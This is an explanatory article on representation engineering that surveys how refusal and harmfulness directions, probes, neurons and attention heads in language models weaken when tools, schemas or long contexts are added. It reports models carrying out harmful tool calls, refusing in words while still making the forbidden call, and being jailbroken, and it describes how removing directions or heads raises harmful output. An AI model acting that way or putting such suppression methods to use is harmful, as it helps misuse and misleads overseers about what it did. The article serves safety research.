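# Representation engineering for keeping safety features active in language models under load

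## Background: activations, safety features and load

Representation engineering is a family of methods for reading and changing a neural network's internal activity while it runs. AI safety researchers use it, among other things, to keep a language model refusing harmful requests when a lot of other material surrounds them. Qwen3-32B, for example, is an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that anyone can download. When a user asks it in a plain chat to book a safe hotel in Newcastle and tell the user's clients where to come for a drug hand-off, it refuses and offers help with something legal. But in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave it the same request along with test tools for searching hotels, looking up client addresses and sending email. The model searched for a hotel, fetched the addresses, wrote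 to three clients and reported that everything was arranged.

The case is typical. On AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for models with tools, the eight open-weight models in that study (8 to 70 billion parameters) refused between 73 and nearly 100 percent of requests in chat. When given tools and told to use them, they refused between 10 and 79 percent; Qwen3-32B fell from 97 to 30 percent. Because a second model judged the chat answers while a program checked the tool calls, the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but refusals fell in all eight models.

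This could happen because the model no longer recognises the request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm but fails to act on it. The written answer is a poor guide to which explanation is right. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which Gemma 3 27B wrote that it could not pull a patient's file without a proper access request, but in the same turn issued the call to pull it, including protected health information. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at what happens inside the model between the request and the answer.

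### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral-7B and 80 in Llama-3.1-70B.

```
text
 → tokens, one vector for each
 → layer 1: attention heads bring in material from earlier tokens;
            a feed-forward block transforms each vector by itself;
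            both ADD their results to the vector
 → layer 2: the same again, on the updated vectors
 → ...
 → last layer, last token: a score for every possible next token
```

Each layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it, so each token has a running total, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. An activation is the vector of numbers in the residual stream for one token at one layer.

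Attention heads are the components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each token, a head computes weights, which sum to one, over that token and those before it. It then uses these weights to average vectors computed from those tokens. Since information flows only forwards, only the last token of the prompt can draw on the entire prompt, and the model predicts the first word of the answer from that position. Both Gupta and colleagues and Rodríguez and colleagues take their main readings there.

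### Concepts as directions

Suppose a researcher runs a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones through a model, records the activation at one layer for the last token of each, and averages the two groups separately. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives an arrow in the space of activations. Scaled to length one, the arrow becomes a direction, *r*. To project a new activation *h* onto it, one multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results:

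*h* · *r* = *h*₁*r*₁ + *h*₂*r*₂ + …

Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of several thousand, and let *r* be (0.6, 0.8). The activation (5, 10) has a projection of 3 + 8 = 11 onto *r*, and the activation (5, 2) has a projection of 3 + 1.6 = 4.6. The first lies further along *r*, so if *r* tracks harm, the model represents the first request as more harmful.

Representation engineering often assumes that a concept as rich as "harmful" can be represented along a line, or direction, in a model's activations. The architecture gives one reason to think so. Apart from a rescaling step, each component of a layer starts by taking weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream. A weighted sum is a projection onto a direction multiplied by a constant, so any later layer can read what the model stores along a direction in a single step. Experience gives another reason, since many concepts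 can be read in this way and pushing activations along the direction often changes behaviour as expected. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, list curved surfaces as an alternative to straight lines and advise some scepticism even where a line works.

A safety signal here is any internal quantity that separates harmful from harmless requests or predicts refusal. A harmfulness direction tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful. It can differ from a refusal direction, which tracks refusal and induces it when added to the activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a refusal direction of this kind.

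Projection gives at least a partial answer to the question about the drug hand-off. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted a harmfulness direction on chat prompts only and applied it to prompts with tools. When they compared a harmful request with a harmless one, the harmful request scored higher 76 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the model, so the information was still present. But at the same reading along a harmfulness direction, the models refused less readily with tools than in chat, and the difference was widest for requests with low readings. Most of the problem therefore seems to lie between recognition and refusal. This is encouraging because engineers can strengthen a signal that is still present.

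### Representation engineering: reading and control

The field takes its name from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). The paper contrasts its approach with mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network from the bottom up, in terms of neurons and the connections between them. It borrows from neuroscience the competing view that researchers should study the pattern of activity across a whole population of neurons. Earlier that year, other researchers had added vectors to the activations of frozen models, a technique they called activation engineering. Zou and colleagues combined this technique with a method of measurement and divided the subject into two parts.

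Reading measures a concept without changing the model. The researcher chooses inputs that differ in the concept, records the activations, fits a direction, and then uses the projection onto that direction as the measurement. Control changes the activations, either by steering or by altering the weights. Steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour, whereas altering the weights makes the model produce different activations by itself.

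A direction that detects a concept well may be of little use for controlling behaviour. For example, a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones might track only the vocabulary of harmful requests, in which case shifting activations along it will do little. Zou and colleagues therefore distinguish four grades of evidence. Correlation shows that the projection onto the direction predicts the concept on new inputs. Manipulation shows that shifting activations along the direction changes behaviour. Termination shows that removing the direction impairs the behaviour, and recovery shows that putting the direction back restores it.

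Their experiment on harmful requests used both halves. They fitted a harmfulness direction in Vicuna-13B, a chat model, from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, and it classified new instructions with more than 90 percent accuracy. Then they added jailbreaks, which are text that gets around a model's refusals. The model refused 99 percent of the harmful instructions without a jailbreak, 65 percent with one jailbreak and 16 percent with another. The direction's accuracy stayed above 90 percent throughout. Vicuna still represented the harm when it complied, as did the models with tools three years later.

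For control they first tried adding the vector *v* to every activation, which also made the model reject more harmless instructions. They did better with a rule that depends on the model's own reading:

*h*′ = *h* + sign(*h* · *v*) *v*

The rule pushes the activation further towards "harmful" if the projection is positive and away from it if the projection is negative. Refusals under the two jailbreaks rose to 84 and 83 percent. Zou and colleagues write that the model kept its efficacy on benign instructions, but this slightly overstates the result, because the share of harmless instructions it followed without any jailbreak fell from 94 to 88 percent. They tested only one model, with 13 billion parameters, on 250 harmful instructions, but this proof of concept was enough to prompt further research.

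That literature has since shifted its emphasis towards control. Wehner and colleagues define representation engineering as manipulating a model's representations to control its behaviour with regard to a concept, which makes reading the representations a first step towards control. Their definition covers changes to weights as well as activations.

### Load, and two senses of attention

Load is anything that competes with the request for the model's processing. It may be a long context, a long chain of reasoning before the answer, or a set of tool specifications (descriptions of what each tool does and which inputs it takes). Load also includes tool outputs, images that are hard to read, and retrieved web pages, which *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) examines.

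The term "load" comes from psychology, where a person who has to keep a string of digits in mind does worse at a second task. For language models it should be treated only as an analogy, because there is no common unit for measuring ten thousand tokens of contract text and three tool descriptions, and different forms of load have different effects. In the experiments of Rodríguez and colleagues, a system prompt that told the model to act as an agent, with no tools attached, barely changed refusals. Showing the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even when they were instructed to answer in prose. The effect also depends on more than length. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, traced most of the weakening they measured to the format of the specifications.

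*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, offers two possible causes for the drop in refusals. One is context dilution, in which tool outputs accumulate and obscure the harmful intent. The other is safety focus displacement, in which the model prioritises describing what the tools returned over considering whether it should help at all. Only dilution depends on the amount of tool output. A short output could displace the model's focus as much as a long one, in which case shortening the context would not help. The drop appeared in every model tested, including closed commercial ones such as Claude Opus 4.7, so at least the behaviour is not limited to small open models.

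Talk of a model's "focus" can confuse two senses of "attention". In the technical sense, attention is the set of weights that determine how much a head copies from each earlier token. In the loose sense, a model "pays attention to safety" if safety considerations affect what it does. Zou and colleagues used the loose sense when they wrote of drawing the model's attention to harmfulness; their method added a vector to the activations and did not set attention weights directly. A model can also attend to a safety rule only in the technical sense, as when a head gives the rule a large weight and copies it faithfully, but the answer is unaffected because later layers don't use the copy.

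A head's weights sum to one, so added tokens can reduce the weight on the request, but they do not always do so, because a head can put nearly all its weight on a handful of tokens in a prompt of any length. Whether the request loses weight under load therefore has to be measured for each head.

### Prompts, training and filters

The simplest of the more familiar ways to make a model safer is a safety prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* reproduces a widely used one, which tells the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". Safety prompts can be used with any model, open or closed, and they often help. Gupta and colleagues took the harmful requests that each model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe tool call once tools were attached. Explicit safety instructions cut the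 share from 25 percent to 3 percent in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 percent to 39 percent in Qwen3-14B. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found 219 cases across six models, including GPT-5.2, in which a model under safety instructions refused in words but still made the forbidden call. A safety prompt is text in the context, so it has to compete with the load like any other text.

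Further training changes the model's weights, usually by showing it good answers or rewarding them. The effect persists and needs nothing extra at run time. However, most refusal training teaches a model what to write in a chat, and the results above suggest that this carries over unevenly to tool calls. Some representation engineering methods also train weights, but they train toward a desired activation rather than a desired text.

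A filter is a separate program or model that inspects the request, the answer or the tool call and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. It doesn't change the main model or need access to its internals, so it also doesn't use what the main model already represents about the request. Pan and colleagues propose an intermediate approach, in which the main model itself gives a preliminary safety verdict on a plainer version of the tool descriptions. This also requires no access to activations.

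Wehner and colleagues claim that, compared with these approaches, representation engineering needs few examples, adds little computation, and can be switched on or off for each request. In the comparisons they collected, it tended to control behaviour better than prompting or training, though prompting sometimes worked better for getting truthful answers. They also note that the field lacks common benchmarks. They list low impact on general capabilities as a strength, but also say that preserving those capabilities still needs work, and the second statement seems the safer guide for now. Developers can combine all four approaches, and representation engineering will probably prove useful as part of such a combination.

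Representation engineering requires reading a model's activations and altering either them or the weights, so only the model's developer and people working with open weights can use it. Most published experiments therefore use open-weight models of roughly 4 to 70 billion parameters. The strongest current models are closed, so outsiders cannot determine whether a direction found in Qwen3-32B has a counterpart in them that behaves in the same way.

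An engineer first finds the safety signal in a setting where the model refuses reliably, then adds load and measures what is lost and whether the loss occurs in recognizing harm or in turning that recognition into refusal. The choice of remedy depends on that measurement, since strengthening a harmfulness direction will not help much if the model already recognizes the harm but its later layers don't use that information. The engineer then tests the remedy on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests. The engineer should finish these tests before trying the remedy on images, audio or driving scenes, where the harmful part of a request may never appear as text.

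## Finding a model's safety signal

The usual way to find a safety signal in plain chat is difference-in-means, the subtraction of two averages described earlier. How well it works depends on the requests, tokens and layers chosen.

### Extracting a direction

The first step is to collect pairs of harmful and harmless requests that are otherwise as similar as possible. For example, "Write an email that tricks a pensioner into sending her bank details" can be paired with "Write an email that reminds a pensioner to check her bank details". Subtracting the model's average activations for one group from those for the other removes what the groups have in common, so the topic and grammar of these emails should have little effect on the result. If the harmful requests were all commands and the harmless ones all questions, the result would partly reflect that difference. The researcher also sets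 some pairs aside for testing.

Next, researchers run each request through the model and record an activation. Chat models wrap the user's words in a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the request and mark where the answer begins. Researchers usually record activations at these tokens. The best layer and token vary by model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports the best refusal vectors at layer 15 and the last token for Gemma 2 2B, and at layer 20 and the eighth token from the end for Qwen 3 8B.

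The researcher then averages each group at the chosen layer and token, and subtracts:

*v* = (mean of *h* over harmful requests) − (mean of *h* over harmless requests)

Dividing *v* by its own length, ‖*v*‖ = √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² + …), gives the direction *r* = *v* / ‖*v*‖. Suppose that activations have only three numbers and that there are three requests of each kind:

```
harmful:     (5, 1, 5)  (6, 3, 5)  (4, 2, 8)    mean (5, 2, 6)
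harmless:    (2, 0, 4)  (4, 1, 3)  (3, 2, 5)    mean (3, 1, 4)

v = (5, 2, 6) − (3, 1, 4) = (2, 1, 2)
length of v = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3
r = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3)
```

The harmful mean projects to 8 on *r* and the harmless mean to 5. A simple test classifies a new request as harmful if its projection exceeds the midpoint, 6.5.

The last step is to try the test on the requests set aside at the start. A harmful request with the activation (5, 1, 7) scores 8.3 and a harmless one with (4, 3, 3) scores 5.7, so the test classifies both correctly. But suppose the first number mostly tracks violent vocabulary. The question "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program, might then have the activation (6, 0, 5) and score 7.3, which the test would classify as harmful. Subtracting averages cannot separate violent words from harm here because the two always occurred together in the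 original six requests.

The length of *v* is worth keeping because it is the distance between the two averages, so adding *v* to the average harmless activation gives the average harmful one. Researchers therefore tend to measure with *r* and steer with a multiple of *v*.

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* made this recipe standard for refusal. In that 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues applied it to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a candidate vector for every combination of layer and template token from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and used 32 more of each for validation. They kept the vector that best induced refusal when added and best prevented it when removed, provided that it otherwise changed the model's behaviour little.

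They then gave the models 100 harmless instructions while adding the chosen vector at every token, at the layer it came from. Models that normally answered such instructions now refused them. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

The harmful instructions came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so their wording was not closely matched. Choosing the vector by its effects partly makes up for this, because a vector that tracked only wording would probably not make a model refuse to discuss a harmless topic such as yoga.

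Later work supports the finding but makes it harder to call the direction "single". *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling et al., 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One direction was enough to induce and suppress safety refusals, and using up to five at once added little. However, different extraction methods produced distinct directions that worked about equally well. When the models refused only because they were instructed to refuse everything, even five directions did not reliably control refusal.

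In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals on safety grounds and replies to requests that lack necessary information. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding almost any of these directions had nearly the same effect of raising refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. An engineer who finds a working refusal direction has therefore found one of several usable directions, and a colleague with other data may find a different one.

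### Recognising harm and refusing

In plain chat, a model refuses nearly every harmful request and answers nearly every harmless one, so subtracting the average activations cannot show whether the resulting direction tracks harm or refusal. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models had answered and harmless ones they had refused. They checked whether the activations for each of these exceptions were closer to those for refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones.

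Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last token of the user's own words, the representations of harmful requests that the model had answered tended to lie closer to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, a few tokens later, they lay closer to those of requests the model had accepted. Harmless requests that the model had refused showed the reverse pattern. The first position thus mostly reflects whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

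Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot show that the two have different functions. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now judged the request dangerous, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In their example of a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which denies that a bomb could cause harm. The refusal direction apparently pushes the model towards negative words regardless of the question.

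A reader of the forum post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as refusing, and that a direction that produces "No" may not mediate refusal at all. The researchers replied that the direction seems to elicit the words of refusal in a fairly shallow way, and they left open whether models have any deeper concept of refusing. The objection matters for models with tools, because some refuse in words while still making the forbidden call, and a direction that reliably produces "Sorry" might not stop the call.

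Recognition and refusal must therefore be measured separately to show which has failed. A low harmfulness reading on a request that the model refuses suggests over-refusal. The harmfulness reading can also be used to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from Qwen2's own activations, and it caught 75 percent of the harmful requests that persuasive framing had got past the model's refusals. Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model, caught 17.8 percent of them. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, so a harmfulness direction should be fitted on requests from many categories. *HARC (2026)*, a later training method, starts from the same separation and tries to tie the harmfulness and refusal directions together.

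The projection of an activation onto a refusal direction is called a refusal score, but the term has other meanings in the literature. Arditi and colleagues use it for a measure of whether an answer contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) uses it for a comparison of the probabilities of different first words, which requires a new list of typical openings for each language.

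### Where steering signals come from

The source of an activation also affects how well a vector built from it steers. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, July 2026) kept the steering method fixed and varied only the text and tokens used to build the vector. The study used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 target behaviours, such as mentioning coffee, sounding cheerful or refusing to answer.

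Vectors averaged over finished answers that displayed the behaviour, such as cheerful answers, performed worst, succeeding 20 percent of the time. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 48 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal lies in what the model is about to do. An activation recorded from a finished answer may show clearly that the answer was cheerful without providing a way to produce another.

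Vectors averaged over prompt and answer together did nearly as well, at 43 percent, which seems to count against this account. Ye and colleagues explain that a model halfway through a cheerful answer is still preparing more cheerful words. They tested this explanation on tasks such as giving the opposite of "big", where the model has nothing left to prepare once it has written "small". On these tasks, vectors from finished answers steered far worse than vectors taken just before the answer.

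Tail subtraction extends the idea of matched pairs. The researcher records one activation just before the behaviour, then another for the same final question and answer opening, but without the instruction and examples that call for the behaviour. Subtracting the second from the first removes the effect of the shared question and formatting. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised the success rate of vectors built from averages to 86 percent, from 60 percent with ordinary contrasting examples.

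The evidence for using the last token before the answer is weaker for refusal. Refusal was one of 20 targets, with 80 test questions, and the models were learning to refuse everything on instruction, the kind of refusal that Wang, Miehling and colleagues found hard to capture. With difference-in-means in Gemma, the last token of the prompt gave 54 percent success, and the last token of a finished refusal gave 63 percent. Another way of building the vector reversed the order. These are the best scores over many combinations of layer and strength, although the last prompt token kept its general advantage when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions. That token is a sensible place to start, but an engineer working on refusal should compare it with other positions.

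### Probes, neurons and attention heads

A linear probe is a small classifier that computes *w* · *h* + *b* from an activation *h*, learning the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. Difference-in-means uses only the average activation of each group, while a probe can also learn to give less weight to activation values that vary widely within each group. With enough examples, a probe usually classifies better, so it is the natural choice for measuring or detecting. It is less dependable for steering because it may rely on something that accompanies refusal without causing it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), pushing activations along a probe's direction produced fewer refusal openings than pushing along a direction optimised to produce them, even though the probe had been trained on the test items.

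Directions and probes describe a whole activation and show little about which components produced it. A developer who wants to retrain or protect particular parts of a model needs a finer method. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into learned features, are one option. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, instead studied neurons, the individual numbers that a feed-forward block computes before it adds its result to the residual stream. They took 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, trained each to follow instructions, and then trained it further to prefer harmless answers. They ran each model from before and after this further training on the same text and ranked every neuron by how much its activation had changed.

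A neuron can change without affecting safety, so the researchers tested the top-ranked neurons by activation patching, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as substituting part of a network's activity from one run into another. For each new token, they ran the safer version, copied the values of its top-ranked neurons into the less safe version, and used that version to generate the token. Patching about 20,000 neurons, or 3 to 6 percent of the total, restored over 90 percent of the safer version's score on BeaverTails, a set of risky prompts. Patching the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the published scores imply that patching closed 71 to 82 percent of the gap between the two versions.

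The method requires copies of a model from before and after safety training, and patching uses values from the safer copy. About 15,000 of the safety neurons also ranked highly for helpfulness, and setting these to the values of a helpfulness-trained copy made the models more helpful and less safe. A classifier trained on 1,500 of the safety neurons with BeaverTails data was moderately good at predicting whether an answer would be harmful, with an average accuracy of 79.4 percent on other benchmarks.

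If the suspicion is that a long context draws attention away from the request, attention heads are the better place to look. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, score each head by disabling it and measuring how far the model's prediction moves. Their score, Ships, is

Ships(*q*, head) = D( *p*(next token | *q*) ‖ *p*(next token | *q*, head disabled) )

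where *q* is a harmful request and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A second version covers a whole dataset by measuring how much the main directions of variation in the last layer's activations rotate when a head is missing. Heads may also work together, so a search procedure, Sahara, starts with the highest-scoring head, then repeatedly adds whichever head causes the largest further change, usually stopping at five or fewer.

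Scoring the heads doesn't require the model to generate full answers, so it takes much less computation. Zhou and colleagues estimate 6 GPU hours for Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 850 for methods that generate an answer after disabling each of its 1,024 heads. Only a few heads mattered. Disabling the top-scoring head raised the average harmful-response rate from 4 to 64 percent in Llama 2, and from 27 to 55 percent in Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model.

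The result depended on how they disabled the heads. Making a head spread its weights evenly over all earlier tokens raised Llama 2's harmful-response rate by more than 60 percentage points when they chose the heads for a whole dataset. Shrinking a head's output while leaving its weights alone barely changed the rate, though this method selected mostly different heads. This suggests that the important heads contribute by picking out particular tokens, which a crowded context might disrupt. Ships registers any change in the prediction, so a head whose loss makes the model write nonsense would also score highly. Someone still has to read the model's answers with the top few heads disabled.

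### Ruling out coincidence

An activation has thousands of numbers and a typical training set has a few hundred requests, so some direction will almost always separate any two groups of those requests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show how misleading this can be in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new requests from the same datasets. Their accuracy on harmful requests from other datasets fell below 50 percent in every case, and for one probe on Llama-3.1-70B it fell from 99.4 to 0.4 percent.

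A probe that had learned nothing would do better than 0.4 percent, so this one had learned something other than harm, probably wording. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests but kept their form, such as by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request about making one, the probes still flagged most of the innocent versions as harmful. When they paraphrased the innocent versions, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 percent. A word-counting classifier with no access to the model had also done nearly as well as the probes on the original data. The training sets probably contributed to the mistake, since the harmful examples were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions. The result therefore supports matching the wording of harmful and harmless examples more strongly than it counts against probes.

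Two simple checks follow from this. The first is to fit the word-counting classifier as a baseline, because an internal signal that does no better may be tracking vocabulary. The second is to hold out whole topics and datasets instead of individual requests. A direction fitted on requests about fraud and violence that also detects harmful requests about drugs is much more likely to track harm than one tested only on more requests about fraud.

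Steering experiments need controls because a hard enough push in any direction will disrupt a model. The usual control is a random direction of the same length. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, subtracting random vectors of matched length left at least 29 of 30 refusals in place. The study also used a stricter control, a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. This direction comes from the same activations and procedure, so it shows what the procedure produces when the labels are meaningless. It had no more effect than the random directions. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) shuffles labels only within each category of question, so that topic alone cannot explain a difference. However, that study used only one random vector, which is a weak control, and it limits its claim to the vectors and two prompt conditions it tested.

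Intervention is the strongest check, and it should include both adding and removing the direction. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), researchers added their direction to prompts that the model had answered and removed it from prompts that the model had refused, and only then used it for measurement. A modest effect does not prove that a direction is wrong, since effect sizes can differ between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that steering increased refusal by a large amount in Llama models and by less in Gemma. Interventions on neurons also need controls. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), researchers used a probe to narrow about a million neurons to about a thousand, then kept only those whose replacement lowered the chance of refusal significantly compared with 300 control neurons.

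Changing a model's behaviour by intervening on a direction is not enough to show what the direction represents. For example, both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction can make a model refuse a request for a cake recipe. Researchers distinguished the two by asking the model a question that each direction pushes it to answer differently. A direction that predicts harm well on new topics but fails to change behaviour can still be useful for flagging harm.

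## Measuring how the signal weakens under load

If a direction separates harmful from harmless requests in plain chat, researchers can also use it to measure how load affects that separation. They keep the model, the requests and the direction the same, and change only the material around each request.

### A controlled comparison

An agent's prompt differs from a chat prompt in several ways at once. It assigns the model a role, sets out rules for calling tools and describes the tools themselves, and all of this makes it longer. If refusals fall, any of these differences could be responsible. The researcher therefore adds them one at a time, and includes a control prompt that is as long as the full agent prompt but contains only harmless filler:

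```
1  request alone
2  request + filler, as long as prompt 5
3  request + role
4  request + role + rules for calling tools
5  request + role + rules for calling tools + tool specifications
```

If the signal drops at prompt 5 but not at prompt 2, length alone does not explain the drop. The same design works for retrieved pages, images or a long chain of reasoning, as long as the filler matches the load in length and position.

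As Pan and colleagues point out, a new direction fitted for each prompt could adapt to the format and hide the change. A refitted direction is still useful as a second measurement. If the chat direction no longer separates the two kinds of request but a refitted one does, the model still encodes the information, but differently.

The researcher also needs to record what the model does on both harmful and harmless requests, because a refusal score cannot replace a count of refusals. The score is still needed, since the count doesn't show why refusals fell. The researcher should also record the harmfulness reading at the request, because the harmfulness direction was nearly unrelated to the refusal direction in Llama 2. For gpt-oss, an open-weight model family from OpenAI, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the two directions.

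Many studies summarise the scores as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. With three requests of each kind there are nine pairs to compare:

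```
                    harmful    harmless     pairs in order   AUROC
plain chat          9, 8, 6    5, 3, 2      9 of 9           1.00
load A              6, 5, 3    4, 2, 1      8 of 9           0.89
load B              4, 3, 1    0, −2, −3    9 of 9           1.00
```

Load B lowers every score by 5, which leaves their order, and so the AUROC, unchanged. But if the later layers produce a refusal only when the score exceeds 5.5, the model now refuses nothing. A researcher who reports only AUROC could miss this failure, because AUROC measures whether the activations still contain the distinction. Comparing the average score with its value in chat shows whether the signal has weakened.

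### Tool specifications

In July 2026 Pan and colleagues used this design to find out which part of an agent's prompt weakens refusal. They took 400 harmful requests from ToolSafety, a dataset of tasks for models with tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each one into a harmless request with as few changes as possible, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They fitted a refusal direction in plain chat on 70 percent of the pairs and measured on the rest. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 percent of the harmful requests in chat and 3 percent in the full agent format. The AUROC of the chat direction fell in all three models they tested:

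| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Plain chat with filler | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Chat + role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| + rules for calling tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| + tool specifications | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same, specifications as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Same, specifications in nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

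Filler reduced the signal in Llama by 0.011, while the full agent prompt reduced it by 0.187. In Qwen, filler accounted for 0.034 of a total loss of 0.115, so the effect of length is not always negligible. Pan and colleagues attribute an average loss of 0.136 to the specifications, but they use plain chat as the baseline, so their figure includes the effect of the role and the rules. The loss between the rules and the specifications averages about 0.10, which is still by far the largest of any step.

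The last two rows of the table separate what the specifications describe from how they look. Agents usually receive them as a schema, a nested format of braces, field names and data types that software can parse. Pan and colleagues rewrote each schema as plain text with the same meaning, roughly like this:

```
schema:  {"name": "send_email",
          "description": "Send an email.",
          "parameters": {"to":   {"type": "string"},
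                         "body": {"type": "string"}}}

text:    send_email(to, body)
         - Send an email.
         - to: the recipient
         - body: the message
```

Flattening the schema in this way recovered about three quarters of the lost AUROC in Llama and Mistral and half of it in Qwen. Keeping the schema but replacing its words with pronounceable nonsense helped Llama and Mistral only slightly and made Qwen a little worse. The format therefore causes most of the loss. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use has taught models to treat a schema as a cue to act. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it.

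Part of the loss occurred because the model stored some of the information along a different direction on agent prompts. A new direction fitted on agent prompts in Llama had an AUROC of 0.834, recovering about half of the chat direction's drop from 0.927 to 0.740.

To see how the format interferes with refusal, they computed a schema direction at each layer:

*s* = mean over harmful requests of (*h* with schema − *h* with plain text)

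where *h* is the activation at the last token of the prompt. In Llama, the cosine similarity between *s* and the refusal direction was negative at every layer, so switching from text to schema always moved harmful requests away from refusal. A schema direction computed from harmless requests pointed away from refusal in the early layers and towards it in the later ones. In the later layers the schema thus pushed the two groups towards each other, which is what a falling AUROC would lead one to expect. The gap was still narrow at the first token of the answer.

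They then subtracted the schema direction from Llama's activations while it generated answers to harmful agent prompts. At strength 4, refusals rose from 5 to 47.5 percent and harmful tool calls fell from 95 to 45 percent, while 7.5 percent of outputs were malformed. At strength 8, harmful calls almost disappeared, but only because 77.5 percent of outputs were malformed, and refusals fell to 20 percent. At strength 12, every output was malformed. The result at strength 4 is good evidence that the schema shift contributes to unsafe calls, though subtracting a random vector of the same length would have been a useful control.

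Their remedy, SafeKeep, uses the preliminary safety verdict described earlier, which the model gives after reading the specifications as plain text. If the verdict is safe, the request goes to the ordinary agent, which still receives the schema because its tools depend on it. If the verdict is unsafe, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts the reply with a few words of refusal for the model to continue. On AgentHarm, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate of four models, including the closed models Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, from 23.8 to 70.6 percent. In a separate test with malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, it reduced the attack success rate from 25.6 to 2.5 percent.

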